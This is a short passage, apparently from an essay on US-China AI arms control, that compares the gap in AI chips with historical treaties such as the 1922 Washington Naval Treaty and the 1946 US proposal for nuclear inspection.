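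China's shortage of chips is a harder problem, because the gap in computing power is large, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were near parity in missiles in 1972. Sufficiency also made sense for nuclear weapons because a country that can certainly destroy its attacker gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so an American president would struggle to say how much is enough. The president could argue that AI beyond some level endangers its owner, but this only works if both governments believe it.

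Weaker countries sometimes accept unequal terms. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit itself to six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. In return, Maurer notes, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China might accept fewer chips for some years if the United States gave up the large training runs that make its own chips so valuable.

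Even so, Japan was much closer to the United States in battleships than China is in AI chips. The nearest nuclear parallel to the present gap is 1946, when the United States was ahead and asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection first. The Soviet Union abstained from the vote on the proposal.
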